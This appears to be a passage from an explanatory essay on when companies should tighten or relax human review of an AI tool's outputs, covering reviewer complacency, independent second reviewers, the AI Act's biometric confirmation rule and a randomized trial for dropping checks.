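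The case for tightening is that people may stop checking faster than the tool improves. At the National Academies workshop, David Bates of Harvard University worried that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy increases, which can introduce more risk. As the break-even calculation showed, if people go from catching 90% of errors to catching 5%, the tool has to make about a tenth as many errors to compensate. A company that has measured only the tool's improvement can't know whether that improvement is large enough.

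A company that needs to tighten its controls could give reviewers fewer cases or restrict what the tool can do, but it shouldn't rely on telling the same people to concentrate harder. It could also add a second reviewer who decides without seeing the first one's answer, which the EDPS describes as a way to avoid bias from the first judgement. The AI Act similarly requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, though it allows exceptions for police and border control.

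The choice depends mainly on what would happen if people caught none of the tool's errors. If the company could accept that outcome and has measured the tool's error rate, keeping a check that nobody performs well only wastes time. If the company couldn't accept it, it needs safeguards that work without anyone's attention, and should relax the human check only after those are in place.

In uncertain cases, the company can run a trial. It first decides what error rate would lead it to bring the check back, then stops checking a randomly chosen half of the low-stakes outputs and audits both halves. It also has to keep enough people who can still do the checking. If the reviewers have moved to other jobs or lost their skill by the time the error rate rises, the restored check will catch fewer errors than it used to.
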